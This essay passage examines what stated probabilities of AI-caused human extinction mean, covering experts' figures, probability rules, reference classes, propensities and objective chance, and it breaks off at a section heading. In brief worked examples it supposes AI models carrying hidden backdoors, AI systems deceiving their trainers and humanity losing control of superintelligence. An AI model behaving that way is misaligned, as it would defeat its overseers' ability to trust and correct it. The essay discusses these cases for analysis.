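# What Probabilities of AI Catastrophe Mean for One-Off Events

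## The numbers people give and the ideas needed to read them

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Axios reprints both posts in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

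People who work on AI call such a number a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. Hubinger's sentence resembles "more than 10% of adults are left-handed", but a large enough survey could settle the claim about left-handedness, and it is much less clear what could settle Hubinger's. AI could kill everyone by 2036 even if the probability was 2%, and humanity could be alive and well in 2036 even if it was 60%. To work out what fact, if any, makes the statement true, we first need to know which event the number refers to and a few rules of arithmetic.

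### Which event?

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for grading expert forecasts, advises forecasters to specify a deadline and an outcome that an observer could check. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites this advice but notes that setting a deadline and waiting is not wholly satisfactory when the outcome is everyone's death. Most published figures don't meet Tetlock's two requirements in the first place. In September 2025, for example, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom), which Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defines as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said that he hated the term and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". His answer describes a different event from the one he was asked about and gives no deadline.

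Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, has used nearly the same number for several events. In 2025, according to the technology site TechSpot, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would eventually take control away from humans. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), sets that remark beside Hubinger's ten-year claim about the death of all humans, which it mistakenly credits to Coxon. A month later, Hinton again gave a figure of 10 to 20% in an interview with the Guardian, this time for human extinction over the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

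Scribner (2026) collects more figures in *Here's how AI could kill us all* and warns that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The table describes each outcome as precisely as the reports allow.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | September 2026 | Axios |
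| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | "coming decades" | October 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes control away from humans | none ("eventually") | 2025 | TechSpot |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | September 2025 | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | around 20% | "doom", not defined further | none | report of September 2026 | Scribner |
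| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", not defined further | none | report of September 2026 | Scribner |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | no number: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom", not defined further | none | report of September 2026 | Scribner |

Some writers define their terms. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. They reserve "existential" for three outcomes that humanity could never reverse: extinction, permanent disempowerment by AI systems, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" more narrowly, to mean only extinction by AI. He mentions that a 30% chance of this within five years is not an extreme position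 in some circles.

The definitions determine which outcomes each figure covers. A world in which everyone is alive, comfortable and permanently powerless is an existential catastrophe for Grey and Segerie, but it doesn't count toward Gowers's x-risk. A pandemic that an AI system helped to design, and that killed a billion people before the rest recovered, might well count as things going really badly for Amodei, but it wouldn't count toward Hubinger's figure. Surveys and forecasting panels report the median of many such answers, but each respondent still has to decide which event to estimate.

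### The rules

Probabilities run from 0 to 1, and an event that is certain to happen has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The rest of the elementary theory follows from these rules and the definition of conditional probability given below. For example, the probability that an event does not happen is 1 minus the probability that it does.

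If B happens whenever A happens, then A cannot be more probable than B. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so anyone who gives more than 10% to extinction by AI before 2036 must give at least as much to existential catastrophe from AI before 2036. One person could therefore consistently hold both Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's "over 10%". Hinton's figures for extinction and loss of control are harder to reconcile. Extinction does not strictly imply a loss of control, because people might use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone without any system escaping control. But if most routes to extinction do involve a loss of control, giving both events the same number leaves little probability for futures in which people lose control and survive. It would be unfair to attribute that conclusion to Hinton, because he gave the two figures more than a year apart and with different deadlines,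 and because in August 2026, as Scribner reports, he told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

A probability can also be written as odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, 25% is 1 to 3, and 50% is 1 to 1. Odds are most useful near the ends of the scale. Going from 99% to Yampolskiy's 99.99% adds less than one percentage point but multiplies the odds by about a hundred, from 99 to 1 up to 9,999 to 1.

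A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. For A given B the notation is P(A|B), and the definition is

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

provided that P(B) is above zero. Much of what experts say about AI has this form. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone builds it without more robust alignment. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people.) If that happened, he went on in the post that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes, "most people could die". Nobody can read a p(doom) off these sentences without also knowing how likely Christiano thinks the "if" is.

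The law of total probability joins the conditional pieces. Write D for the event that AI kills everyone within ten years, and S for the event that somebody builds superintelligence in that time. Then

P(D) = P(D|S) × P(S) + P(D|not S) × P(not S).

Suppose Ruth thinks superintelligence is 50% likely within the decade, and puts the probability of extinction at 20% if it comes and 1% if it does not. Her total probability of extinction is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 10.5%. Omar thinks superintelligence is only 20% likely, but puts the probability of extinction at 50% if it comes and, like Ruth, 1% if it does not. His total is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 10.8%. Both could agree with Hubinger's sentence. But if superintelligence arrived next spring, and neither learned anything else from its arrival, Ruth would put the probability of extinction at 20% and Omar at 50%.

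Conditional probabilities also show how much a risk estimate depends on its deadline. The probability of getting through ten years is the probability of getting through the first, times the probability of getting through the second given the first, and so on. If we assume for simplicity that the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over a decade is about 1.05% a year, since 0.9895 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.9. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, retells Hubinger's claim as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030". At 1.05% a year, the risk up to the end of 2030 would be only about 4.4%. Reaching 10% by then would take about 2.4% a year, so the retelling more than doubles the yearly risk. It may distort the claim even more, because Hubinger also said, as TechSpot reports, that the risk from current models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising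 from AI systems that improve themselves. If he places most of the danger late in the decade, the risk before 2031 would be below 4.4%.

The same yearly rate over a century gives 65%. Because the total depends on the period, an older figure from Emad Mostaque, the co-founder of Stability AI, is hard to interpret. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes him as giving 50% over "an undefined time period". If the risk is the same every year, his figure could imply a higher yearly risk than Hubinger's or a much lower one.

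Bayes' rule is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI model contains a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Her test raises an alarm on 80% of models that have a backdoor and 20% of models that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a backdoor, and 80 of those would set off the alarm. The other 900 would be clean, but 180 of them would set it off too. Only 80 of the 260 alarms would be correct, so if the alarm goes off, her new probability should be about 31%. Many people expect something closer to 80% because they forget how many models were clean to begin with.

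The calculation is shorter in odds. She starts at 1 to 9 and multiplies by four, because the alarm is four times as likely with a backdoor as without one, and gets 4 to 9. If the test had raised no alarm, she would have multiplied by one quarter instead and got odds of 1 to 36, a probability of a little under 3%.

The auditor can find her 80% and 20% by planting backdoors in some models and running the test on them. No one has a similar procedure for extinction. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and would rather people did not voice such numbers at all. Bayes' rule applies in both cases, but it only specifies how a probability should change given the inputs, not how to obtain them.

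### Credence and chance

Ann tosses a fair coin, catches it and covers it with her hand. Most people would agree that the chance of heads was one half while the coin was in the air. Now the chance is 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. Ben, across the table, hasn't seen how it landed, so he is still right to be 50% confident of heads. Ann then peeks. The coin hasn't moved, but her confidence in heads changes to 1 or 0, while Ben's stays at one half.

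Ann's credence changed. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The coin's chance, a probability that is a feature of the world and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, was settled when the coin landed. Ann and Ben have different credences about the same coin, and neither has made a mistake.

Credence and chance can also differ before the toss. Suppose Ben knows that somebody has bent the coin so that it favours one side by 70 to 30, but has no idea which side. The chance of heads is either 0.7 or 0.3. By the law of total probability, his credence should be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, even though he knows the chance is not 0.5. Someone who gives 10% to an AI catastrophe could likewise be quite sure that the chance, if there is one, is either far above 10% or close to zero.

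Hubinger's "I personally think" sounds like a report of credence, but people also say "I think" when they are estimating something outside themselves, such as the height of a building. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what a probability is, and on each of them a different fact would make his statement true. If probability is frequency, the share of cases of some kind in which an outcome occurs, his claim is about how often situations like ours end in extinction. If it is chance, his claim is that the world as it stood in September 2026 had a physical tendency of more than 10% towards extinction. If it is the support that evidence gives to a claim, regardless of what anyone believes, the relevant fact is how strongly the evidence available in 2026 points to extinction within ten years. If it is credence, the relevant fact is how confident Hubinger is that extinction will happen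 in that time.

### What makes an event one-off

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied, in a Guardian interview that 凤凰网 describes, that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. He said that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. The comparison conveys that seriousness, but it doesn't explain where a 10% chance of AI catastrophe comes from. A manufacturer can estimate a car's chance of overturning by sending a hundred cars of the same model round the same bend and counting the ones that roll, but nobody can run repeated trials of an AI catastrophe.

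Nobody can do this with the arrival of superintelligence, which is a one-off event, meaning one that cannot be repeated under relevantly similar conditions. The word "relevantly" matters because every event is unique if described in enough detail. Ann's toss came from a particular thumb on a particular afternoon, but people count it together with other tosses because they believe the differences don't affect how often heads comes up. The same kind of assumption is still fairly safe for commercial flights but shakier for American presidential elections, since there have been only about sixty, and the electorate, the parties and the voting rules changed along the way.

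Extinction by AI lies at the far end of this scale both because it has never happened and because it can happen at most once. The first heart transplant also had no precedent, but surgeons went on to perform thousands more.

Describing the event more loosely makes it more like a repeatable one. Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the likelihood of AI-caused disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Smaller disasters can recur, so observers can count them, and Harford suggests that we might well learn something about the larger risks from them. That is possible if small AI disasters resemble large ones in the respects that matter, but anyone who counts them together is already assuming that they do.

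## Probability as frequency, and the choice of reference class

Insurers get most of their probabilities by counting, and some philosophers have held that a probability is just a count. John Venn argued in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that the probability of a male birth is nothing more than the proportion of births that are male. This view, now called finite frequentism, equates the probability of an outcome with the share of cases in which it occurs within a finite class of actual cases, known as the reference class.

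Finite frequentism makes probability a public fact, which should appeal to anyone who distrusts gut feelings about AI. But it goes wrong when there are few cases to count. Alan Hájek's *“Mises redux” — Redux* (1996) gives fifteen arguments against it, of which the problem of the single case bears most directly on AI. Suppose Ann tosses a new coin once and then melts it down. The share of heads is either 0 or 1, so on Venn's definition the coin's probability of heads was also 0 or 1, however evenly balanced it was. More tosses help only a little. If she tosses it 101 times before melting it, it still cannot be a fair coin, because no whole number is half of 101. We would normally say that 51 heads in 101 tosses is good evidence of a fair coin, but a finite frequentist has to say the probability of heads was 51/101.

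A reference class could contain only the decade that began in September 2026. The frequency of extinction in that class would be 1 if AI kills everyone and 0 if it doesn't. Hubinger's "more than 10%" would then be true in the same circumstances as "more than 90%", which can't be what he meant.

### Sequences that never end

Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach, who worked out their theories mainly between the world wars, replaced the finite class with an endless sequence. If k is the number of heads in the first n tosses, the probability of heads is the value that k/n approaches as n grows without limit:

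P(heads) = lim (n → ∞) k/n.

The frequency in a finite run can now differ from the true probability, as it should be able to. Von Mises added the condition that the sequence be random, meaning that nobody can pick out a subsequence with a different limit by a rule fixed in advance, such as "take every third toss" or "take every toss that follows a head". He called a sequence that meets both conditions a collective and held that probability has no meaning outside one.

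Von Mises accepted that, on this view, single events have no probability. An insurer may find that about 1.1% of insured men die at a certain age, but for von Mises that figure applies only to the class of men, and the probability that one particular man will die this year "has no meaning at all for us". By that standard Hubinger's 10% is not a probability, so it can't be too high or too low. The same standard rules out the sceptic Yann LeCun's remark that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust, because it compares two one-off events.

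Reichenbach was more lenient. He let people apply a class's probability to a single case, as a kind of wager, and advised them to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics.

Hájek also objects to defining probability by an endless sequence of tosses. Nobody has ever tossed a coin infinitely often, and any real coin would wear out, so the definition refers to what would have happened in a world very unlike ours. It isn't clear that there is any fact about how those tosses would have gone. A fair coin could even land heads every time. Dismissing that outcome because it has probability zero would be circular, since the definition is supposed to explain what "probability" means.

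A limiting frequency can also depend on the order of the cases. If heads and tails alternate forever, the limiting frequency of heads is one half. Rearranging the same infinite collection of results so that two heads come before each tail changes the limit to two thirds. Real tosses happen in an order, but imaginary copies of the Earth in 2026 don't, so "the limiting share of Earths that end in catastrophe" has no definite value until someone chooses an order for them.

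Defenders of von Mises answer that infinite sequences are idealisations, like the frictionless planes of mechanics. That seems a reasonable defence for coin tosses and deaths among insured men, where a long actual sequence resembles the infinite one. It does not apply to extinction by AI, because there is no actual sequence to idealise.

### The reference class problem

Even when there are plenty of cases, a frequentist has to decide which ones to count. Venn gave an invented example. Suppose that Madeira's climate harms nine in ten English people who move there but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both frequencies are correct, but they support opposite answers about whether he should go. This is called the reference class problem, and it arises because one event belongs to many classes and its probability changes with the class.

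Reichenbach advised narrowing the class, which helps if there are records of English patients with tuberculosis in Madeira. But Smith also has an age, a diet and a family history, and if we keep adding such details, the class soon contains only Smith.

AI catastrophe can be counted in at least as many ways. The table uses rounded figures to show how often the outcome was extinction in each reference class. When a class contains no extinctions, the plain frequency is zero, which few people would accept as a forecast. The last column therefore applies Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction that replaces the frequency s/n with (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of extinctions in n cases.

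| Reference class | Record of extinctions | Plain frequency | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal species, judged by the fossil record | about 1 per million species per year | 0.001% per decade | no real change |
| Mammal species since 1500 | about 80 of 5,500 | 0.03% per decade | no real change |
| Other kinds of human that shared the Earth with *Homo sapiens* | 4 of 4 | 100%, over many thousands of years | 83% |
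| Industrial revolutions: steam, electricity, computing | 0 of 3 | 0% | 20% per revolution |
| Dangerous technologies: poison gas, nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, laboratory-made viruses | 0 of 4 | 0% | 17% per technology |
| A longer list of 40 dangerous technologies | 0 of 40 | 0% | 2.4% per technology |

The rows cover different periods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they would still disagree if converted to the same period. Each class is based on a real feature of the case. Humans are a mammal species, advanced AI might outmatch us as we outmatched the Neanderthals, and it is also an economic upheaval and a human invention. We can't tell from the records which of these resemblances matters. The two rows on technology differ by a factor of seven only because one person's list was longer.

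The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, for a reason that doesn't apply to the mammal figures. If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it, so any such list will show no human extinctions.

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that replacing frequencies with another theory of probability won't get rid of the reference class problem. He finds versions of it in every major interpretation of probability, including the one on which a probability is a person's credence. That seems surprising at first, because Omar reached his 10.8% by combining his own degrees of confidence, without any reference class.

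Whether Omar escapes the reference class problem depends on what else we require of his credence. The most permissive subjectivists require only that a person's credences obey the rules of probability. Omar's do, but so would those of someone equally consistent who arrived at 0.001% or 99%. Hájek objects that this view avoids the problem by leaving it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's actions. Most people think Omar's credence should also respond to known frequencies, and then he has to decide whether the mammals or the technologies deserve more weight. Taking everything he knows into account doesn't settle this, because the class of cases that match everything he knows has only one member and gives him no frequency to use. So Hájek's claim seems right about any credence that is supposed to respond to data, and other people have little reason to heed the credences that escape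 it.

His own remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. The probability of extinction given that we are a mammal species and the probability given that we have built a new technology can then differ without conflicting. He concedes that a person who must act still has to choose which condition to use.

### Does AI have a usable class?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no reference class is good enough for estimating the risk of extinction by AI. They call the difference between this risk and more predictable ones "a matter of degree, not kind". A frequency is a good guide to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. The resemblance is very close for coin tosses. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might shift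 by 20% depending on the choice of past data, but that is accurate enough for the business to work. Past cases are a poorer guide to political crises, and poorer still to extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as possible classes. They object that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

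Asteroids are a contrasting case. No human has recorded an impact large enough to end civilisation, so the recorded frequency is zero there as well. But astronomers have data on thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as impact energy rises. Researchers can credibly extend that relation to sizes nobody has seen because large and small rocks obey the same laws. They can also use nuclear test data and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

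Data alone wouldn't be enough. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal takes a statistical curve that researchers fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over about fifty years and extends it to an attack that kills everyone. The result is 3 in a billion over the next fifty years, and titotal advises against taking it seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the calculation extends it over seven more. A slight downward bend in the line would make the result a thousand times smaller. Harford's hope of learning about large AI disasters from small ones faces the same difficulty with far less data. titotal adds that a count of deaths so far would describe present systems, while people are worried about future ones. Even for asteroids, the count gives only the chance that one arrives.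 It doesn't cover whether humanity would manage to deflect it, which depends on what people do.

Tetlock had already replied to such arguments in a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote. He pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which seemed unprecedented in 2015 because no country had ever left, could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency, and that there are records of all three. He defends the same approach for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. On this view, calling an event unique usually means that nobody has yet looked for a broad enough reference class.

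He is right that there is always a reference class. The Greek case is encouraging because its classes have many members and involve familiar things, such as governments under financial pressure. A forecaster can start from the frequencies in several of these classes and adjust for the details. But the starting points in the table above range from 0.001% to 83%, so the final estimate would depend almost entirely on the adjustment.

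Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, place events on a continuum from white swans to black ones, with COVID-19 as a greyish case that textbooks had warned about. Tetlock's forecasters did well in tournaments about events that the question setters thought 10 to 90% likely. He and his colleagues accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the gains to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but they add that nobody has found the point at which that happens.

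People can invent a worst-case story about almost any technology, as opponents of genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider did. A government that refuses to judge how probable such stories are can't dismiss the silly ones, which is an argument against abstaining altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to make such judgements themselves when they remark that governments rightly don't worry much about alien invasion, which has no reference class either. I think most readers of the table would agree that their case against reading a number off past frequencies is strong, but it doesn't establish that people can do without probabilities for events that have no past frequencies.

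### Replaying the world

Researchers can supply the missing cases in a game world. Freeciv is a free strategy game, modelled on the *Civilization* series, in which rival societies found cities, develop technologies and fight. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI systems predict events, uses it as a test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains that Freeciv is useful because researchers can replay a saved game as many times as they like and observe the entire distribution of outcomes. They can also change a single thing in the save and see what difference it makes.

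In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a forecaster, usually an AI model, gets a report on a game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns. In one game, a people called the Komi hold 19 cities at turn 60, and the forecaster must say how likely they are to have more than 25 at turn 240. The computer then continues the game. In some trials, the researchers first alter the saved game, for example by adding 500 gold to a treasury, and ask for a forecast of the altered game.

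Disasters that would be rare in real life are easy to collect in the game. In one analysis of the game's questions, an AI model assigned only a 10% chance to the treasury falling below certain levels. At the longest forecast horizons, it fell below them about half the time.

So far, the benchmark has graded each forecast against a single continuation of the game. Lee and colleagues propose later running the same starting position many times, with different random seeds to change the dice rolls, and grading forecasts against the resulting frequency. If the Komi passed 25 cities in 620 of 1,000 runs, a forecast of 60% would be close and one of 95% would be poor, regardless of how any single run turned out.

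This is about as near as anyone has come to the hypothetical frequencies that Hájek attacks, and in Freeciv most of his objections lose their force. The runs can actually take place. The definition doesn't need an infinite sequence, because a seed is a number of limited length, so there are finitely many. With enough computing time, someone could in principle run every seed and count the outcomes, and the order of the runs wouldn't change the result.

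Replaying a saved game works because the programmers have settled what stays fixed and what varies. The save file fixes the map, the cities and the treasuries, the rules stay the same, and only the random seed changes. No such file exists for the Earth in September 2026, and, as Lee and colleagues note of real-world forecasting, "only one history is realized". Researchers could build a simulation of AI development and replay that, but the frequencies would describe the simulation, and they would be only as reliable as its assumptions about how superintelligence behaves.

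Even if somebody could rerun the Earth many times, they would have to specify what may differ between replays. If every replay starts from the same state and the laws of nature are deterministic, all the replays end the same way and the frequency of catastrophe is 0 or 1. The frequency can fall between 0 and 1 only if the laws involve chance or the replays begin differently, for example with a different winner of the next American election or an alignment problem that is easier to solve. If the replays begin differently, somebody has to decide how many get the easier problem, and the share that end in catastrophe will depend on that decision.

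## Objective chance: does AI catastrophe have a true probability?

Most people would say that a coin tossed once and then melted down still had some chance of landing heads. Karl Popper, who began as a frequentist, came to agree. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *The propensity approach*, his main complaint about the frequency theory was that it did not account for the probabilities of single events.

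In one of Popper's examples, somebody throws a loaded die many thousands of times and gets a six in a quarter of the throws, but swaps in a fair die for three throws scattered through the sequence. Those three throws belong to a sequence in which the frequency of sixes is a quarter, yet nearly everyone would put the probability of a six on each of them at one sixth. A frequentist can reply that they belong to a different sequence, the one the fair die would produce if somebody kept throwing it. Popper pointed out that the frequentist is then defining the sequence by the physical conditions that generate it, so we may as well say that the probability belongs to those conditions. He called this kind of probability a propensity, meaning the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome.

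### Long-run and single-case propensities

Donald Gillies takes a propensity to be the tendency of repeatable conditions to produce a certain frequency over many repetitions. Experimenters can test claims about such propensities, but a propensity doesn't guarantee the frequency. *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability* points out that every possible sequence of n throws of a fair die has the same probability, (1/6)ⁿ. Ten sixes in a row are as probable as any other particular run of ten, about 1 in 60 million. A fair die would therefore only very probably show a six in about a sixth of a long series of throws, so the theory relies on the concept of probability that it set out to explain.

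In his later work, Popper held that a propensity belongs to a particular trial and depends on the whole situation at the time. Ronald Giere and David Miller also defend single-case propensities. Miller argues in *Single-case probabilities* (1991) that no other objective theory makes proper sense of both single cases and the long run. On this view, the world of September 2026 could have had a 10% tendency towards extinction by AI within ten years. But the whole situation never recurs, so nobody can measure the tendency by repetition. We can also trace a bent coin's bias to the bend, but it is unclear what would have been physically different about the world if its tendency towards extinction had been 20%.

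### Humphreys's paradox

Causes come before their effects, so a tendency to produce something should run forward in time. Conditional probabilities run in both directions, and in 1985 Paul Humphreys showed that this makes trouble for propensities. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses one of his examples, in which a source emits a photon that has a 0.5 chance of hitting a half-silvered mirror. Suppose that a photon that hits the mirror has a 0.5 chance of passing through it, and that a photon that misses obviously can't. Then

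P(hit and pass) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Only photons that hit can pass, so P(pass) is also 0.25, and the definition of conditional probability gives

P(hit | pass) = 0.25 / 0.25 = 1

P(hit | no pass) = 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3.

These are the right credences for somebody who learns whether the photon passed through, but they make no sense as tendencies. The photon reaches the mirror before it passes through, and nothing that happens later can affect whether it got there, so its tendency to hit should be 0.5 whether or not it passes through. But if we set P(hit | pass) to 0.5, Bayes' rule gives P(pass | hit) = 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.25, which contradicts the 0.5 we started with.

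The same thing happens with forecasts about AI. Ruth put the probability of extinction within the decade at 10.5%, with 10 of those percentage points coming from futures in which somebody builds superintelligence. By her figures, the probability that somebody built superintelligence, given that AI killed everyone, is 10/10.5, or about 95%. That is a sensible inference about what probably led to the disaster, but extinction has no tendency to make people build superintelligence beforehand.

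Schwarz replies that a propensity always belongs to a set-up. The photon source has a tendency to produce photons that pass through the mirror and a tendency to produce photons that both hit it and pass through. P(hit | pass) is the ratio of the second to the first, and it doesn't have to be treated as a backward influence. This seems enough to remove the contradiction, but it means that a conditional probability doesn't always measure how strongly one event tends to bring about another. *Propensities and pragmatism* recommends going further and giving up the claim that propensities are probabilities. According to Lyon, in *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, a different set of axioms can also solve the paradox if there are no backward propensities, but a more general form of the problem survives.

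### From chance to credence

Whatever chance turns out to be, it ought to guide what we expect. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), turned this thought into a rule that he called the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x.

Here C is the credence of a reasonable person who starts with no evidence, X is the proposition that the chance of A at some time t is x, and E is any other evidence that is admissible at t. Evidence is admissible if it bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. Facts about history up to t are generally admissible, however hard they would be to discover. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* uses a reliable crystal ball as an example of inadmissible evidence. Someone who has seen in it that the coin will land heads should be nearly certain of heads, even if the chance is one half.

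Lewis imagines a person who is sure that a coin is fair even though it has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. As long as the person stays sure, which may be unreasonable, their credence in heads on the next toss should be 50%, because past tosses are relevant only as evidence about the chance.

Ben's credence that the bent coin would land heads was an average of the two chances it might have had. The Principal Principle turns this into a general rule for anyone who is unsure of a chance:

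C(A) = the sum, over every possible value x, of x × C(the chance of A is x).

Suppose Nadia is unsure of the chance, as of today, that AI kills everyone within ten years. She is 60% confident that this chance is 1%, 30% confident that it is 10%, and 10% confident that it is 70%. Her credence in extinction should be

0.60 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.106.

She can agree with Hubinger that the figure is over 10% and still think the chance is most probably 1%. About two thirds of her 10.6% comes from a hypothesis she thinks is 90% likely to be false.

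Viktor also gives 10.6%, but he is certain that the chance is exactly that. Suppose a study then finds that existing AI systems deceive their trainers more often than anyone had thought. Nadia thinks this result is three times as likely if the chance of extinction is 70% as it is under either of her other hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the three hypotheses becomes 50%, 25% and 25%, and her credence in extinction rises to 20.5%. Viktor's stays at 10.6%, a difference nobody could have predicted from their identical answers to "What's your p(doom)?" The study concerns systems that already existed, so it doesn't change the chance itself, and Viktor has no uncertainty about what that chance is.

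### The chance as of today

The chance of an event can change over time. Lewis describes someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork, hoping to reach the centre by noon. The chance of success might be 42% at the start. Unlucky turns lower it to 26% by 11:30, and better ones raise it to 78% by 11:45. At 11:49 the walker reaches the centre, and from then on the chance that they reached it by noon is 100%.

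"The chance that AI kills everyone before September 2036" needs a second date, the date at which the chance holds. If Hubinger was estimating a chance, it was presumably the chance in September 2026. Someone who puts it at 3% in 2031 would not be contradicting him, since treaties, discoveries or luck could have lowered it by then. If people are still alive in September 2036, the chance of extinction before that date will be 0 from then on, but it could still have been 40% in September 2026.

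The chance as of today also depends on facts that are already settled, including those nobody knows. If the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence is already settled, it affects today's chance, even though Nadia doesn't know it and has to average over the possibilities. That would explain how she could think the chance was either tiny or very large.

### If the future is already fixed

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the complete state of the world at any one time allows only one future, so the state of the world in September 2026 already determined whether AI would kill everyone by 2036. Popper and Lewis both concluded that a deterministic world has no chances except 0 and 1.

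Jonathan Schaffer (2007) argued for this conclusion at length, and Glynn's *Deterministic Chance* (2010) sets out Schaffer's arguments before rejecting them. One argument uses the Principal Principle. Lewis showed that this principle makes the chance of an event equal to the credence a reasonable person would have after learning the laws of nature and the complete history of the world so far. In a deterministic world, the laws and history imply what will happen, so that person's credence would be 1 or 0, and the chance must also be 1 or 0. Another argument is that anything with a chance above zero must be possible given the actual history and laws. Deterministic laws allow only one continuation, so extinction cannot have a 10% chance while survival has a 90% chance.

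Schaffer's view would leave Nadia with only two hypotheses, that the chance of extinction is 1 and that it is 0. Her confidence that the chance is 1 would be the same as her confidence that extinction will happen, so the weighted average would return the credence she started with. The Principal Principle would therefore give her no guidance.

Physicists have not settled whether our world is deterministic. On the standard "collapse" interpretations of quantum mechanics, some fundamental events are random. The laws are deterministic in David Bohm's interpretation and in the many-worlds interpretation, where branch weights serve as probabilities. Randomness among particles would allow some events to have intermediate chances, but extinction might not be one of them. If the outcome would be the same almost however the particles behaved over ten years, the chance of extinction would still be very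 close to 0 or 1.

Glynn replies to Schaffer that chances are relative to a level of description. If two pea plants each carry one dominant and one recessive gene for pea shape, and likewise for colour, Mendel's laws give each offspring a 0.25 chance of having a matching pair of genes for each trait. Perhaps someone who knew the position of every molecule could predict with certainty which genes an offspring would inherit. But Glynn holds that the biological law and the chance in it are still real, and that Schaffer's arguments only show that there are no such chances in physics at the level of particles. McCoy's *No Chances in a Deterministic World* (2019) rejects this kind of compromise and argues that physicists can use probabilities in deterministic theories without treating them as chances.

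Even if Glynn is right about peas, extinction by AI may not have an intermediate chance. Mendel's laws summarise a great many crosses, but no science has a comparable law about how often civilisations that build superintelligence survive.

### Chances from the best summary of the world

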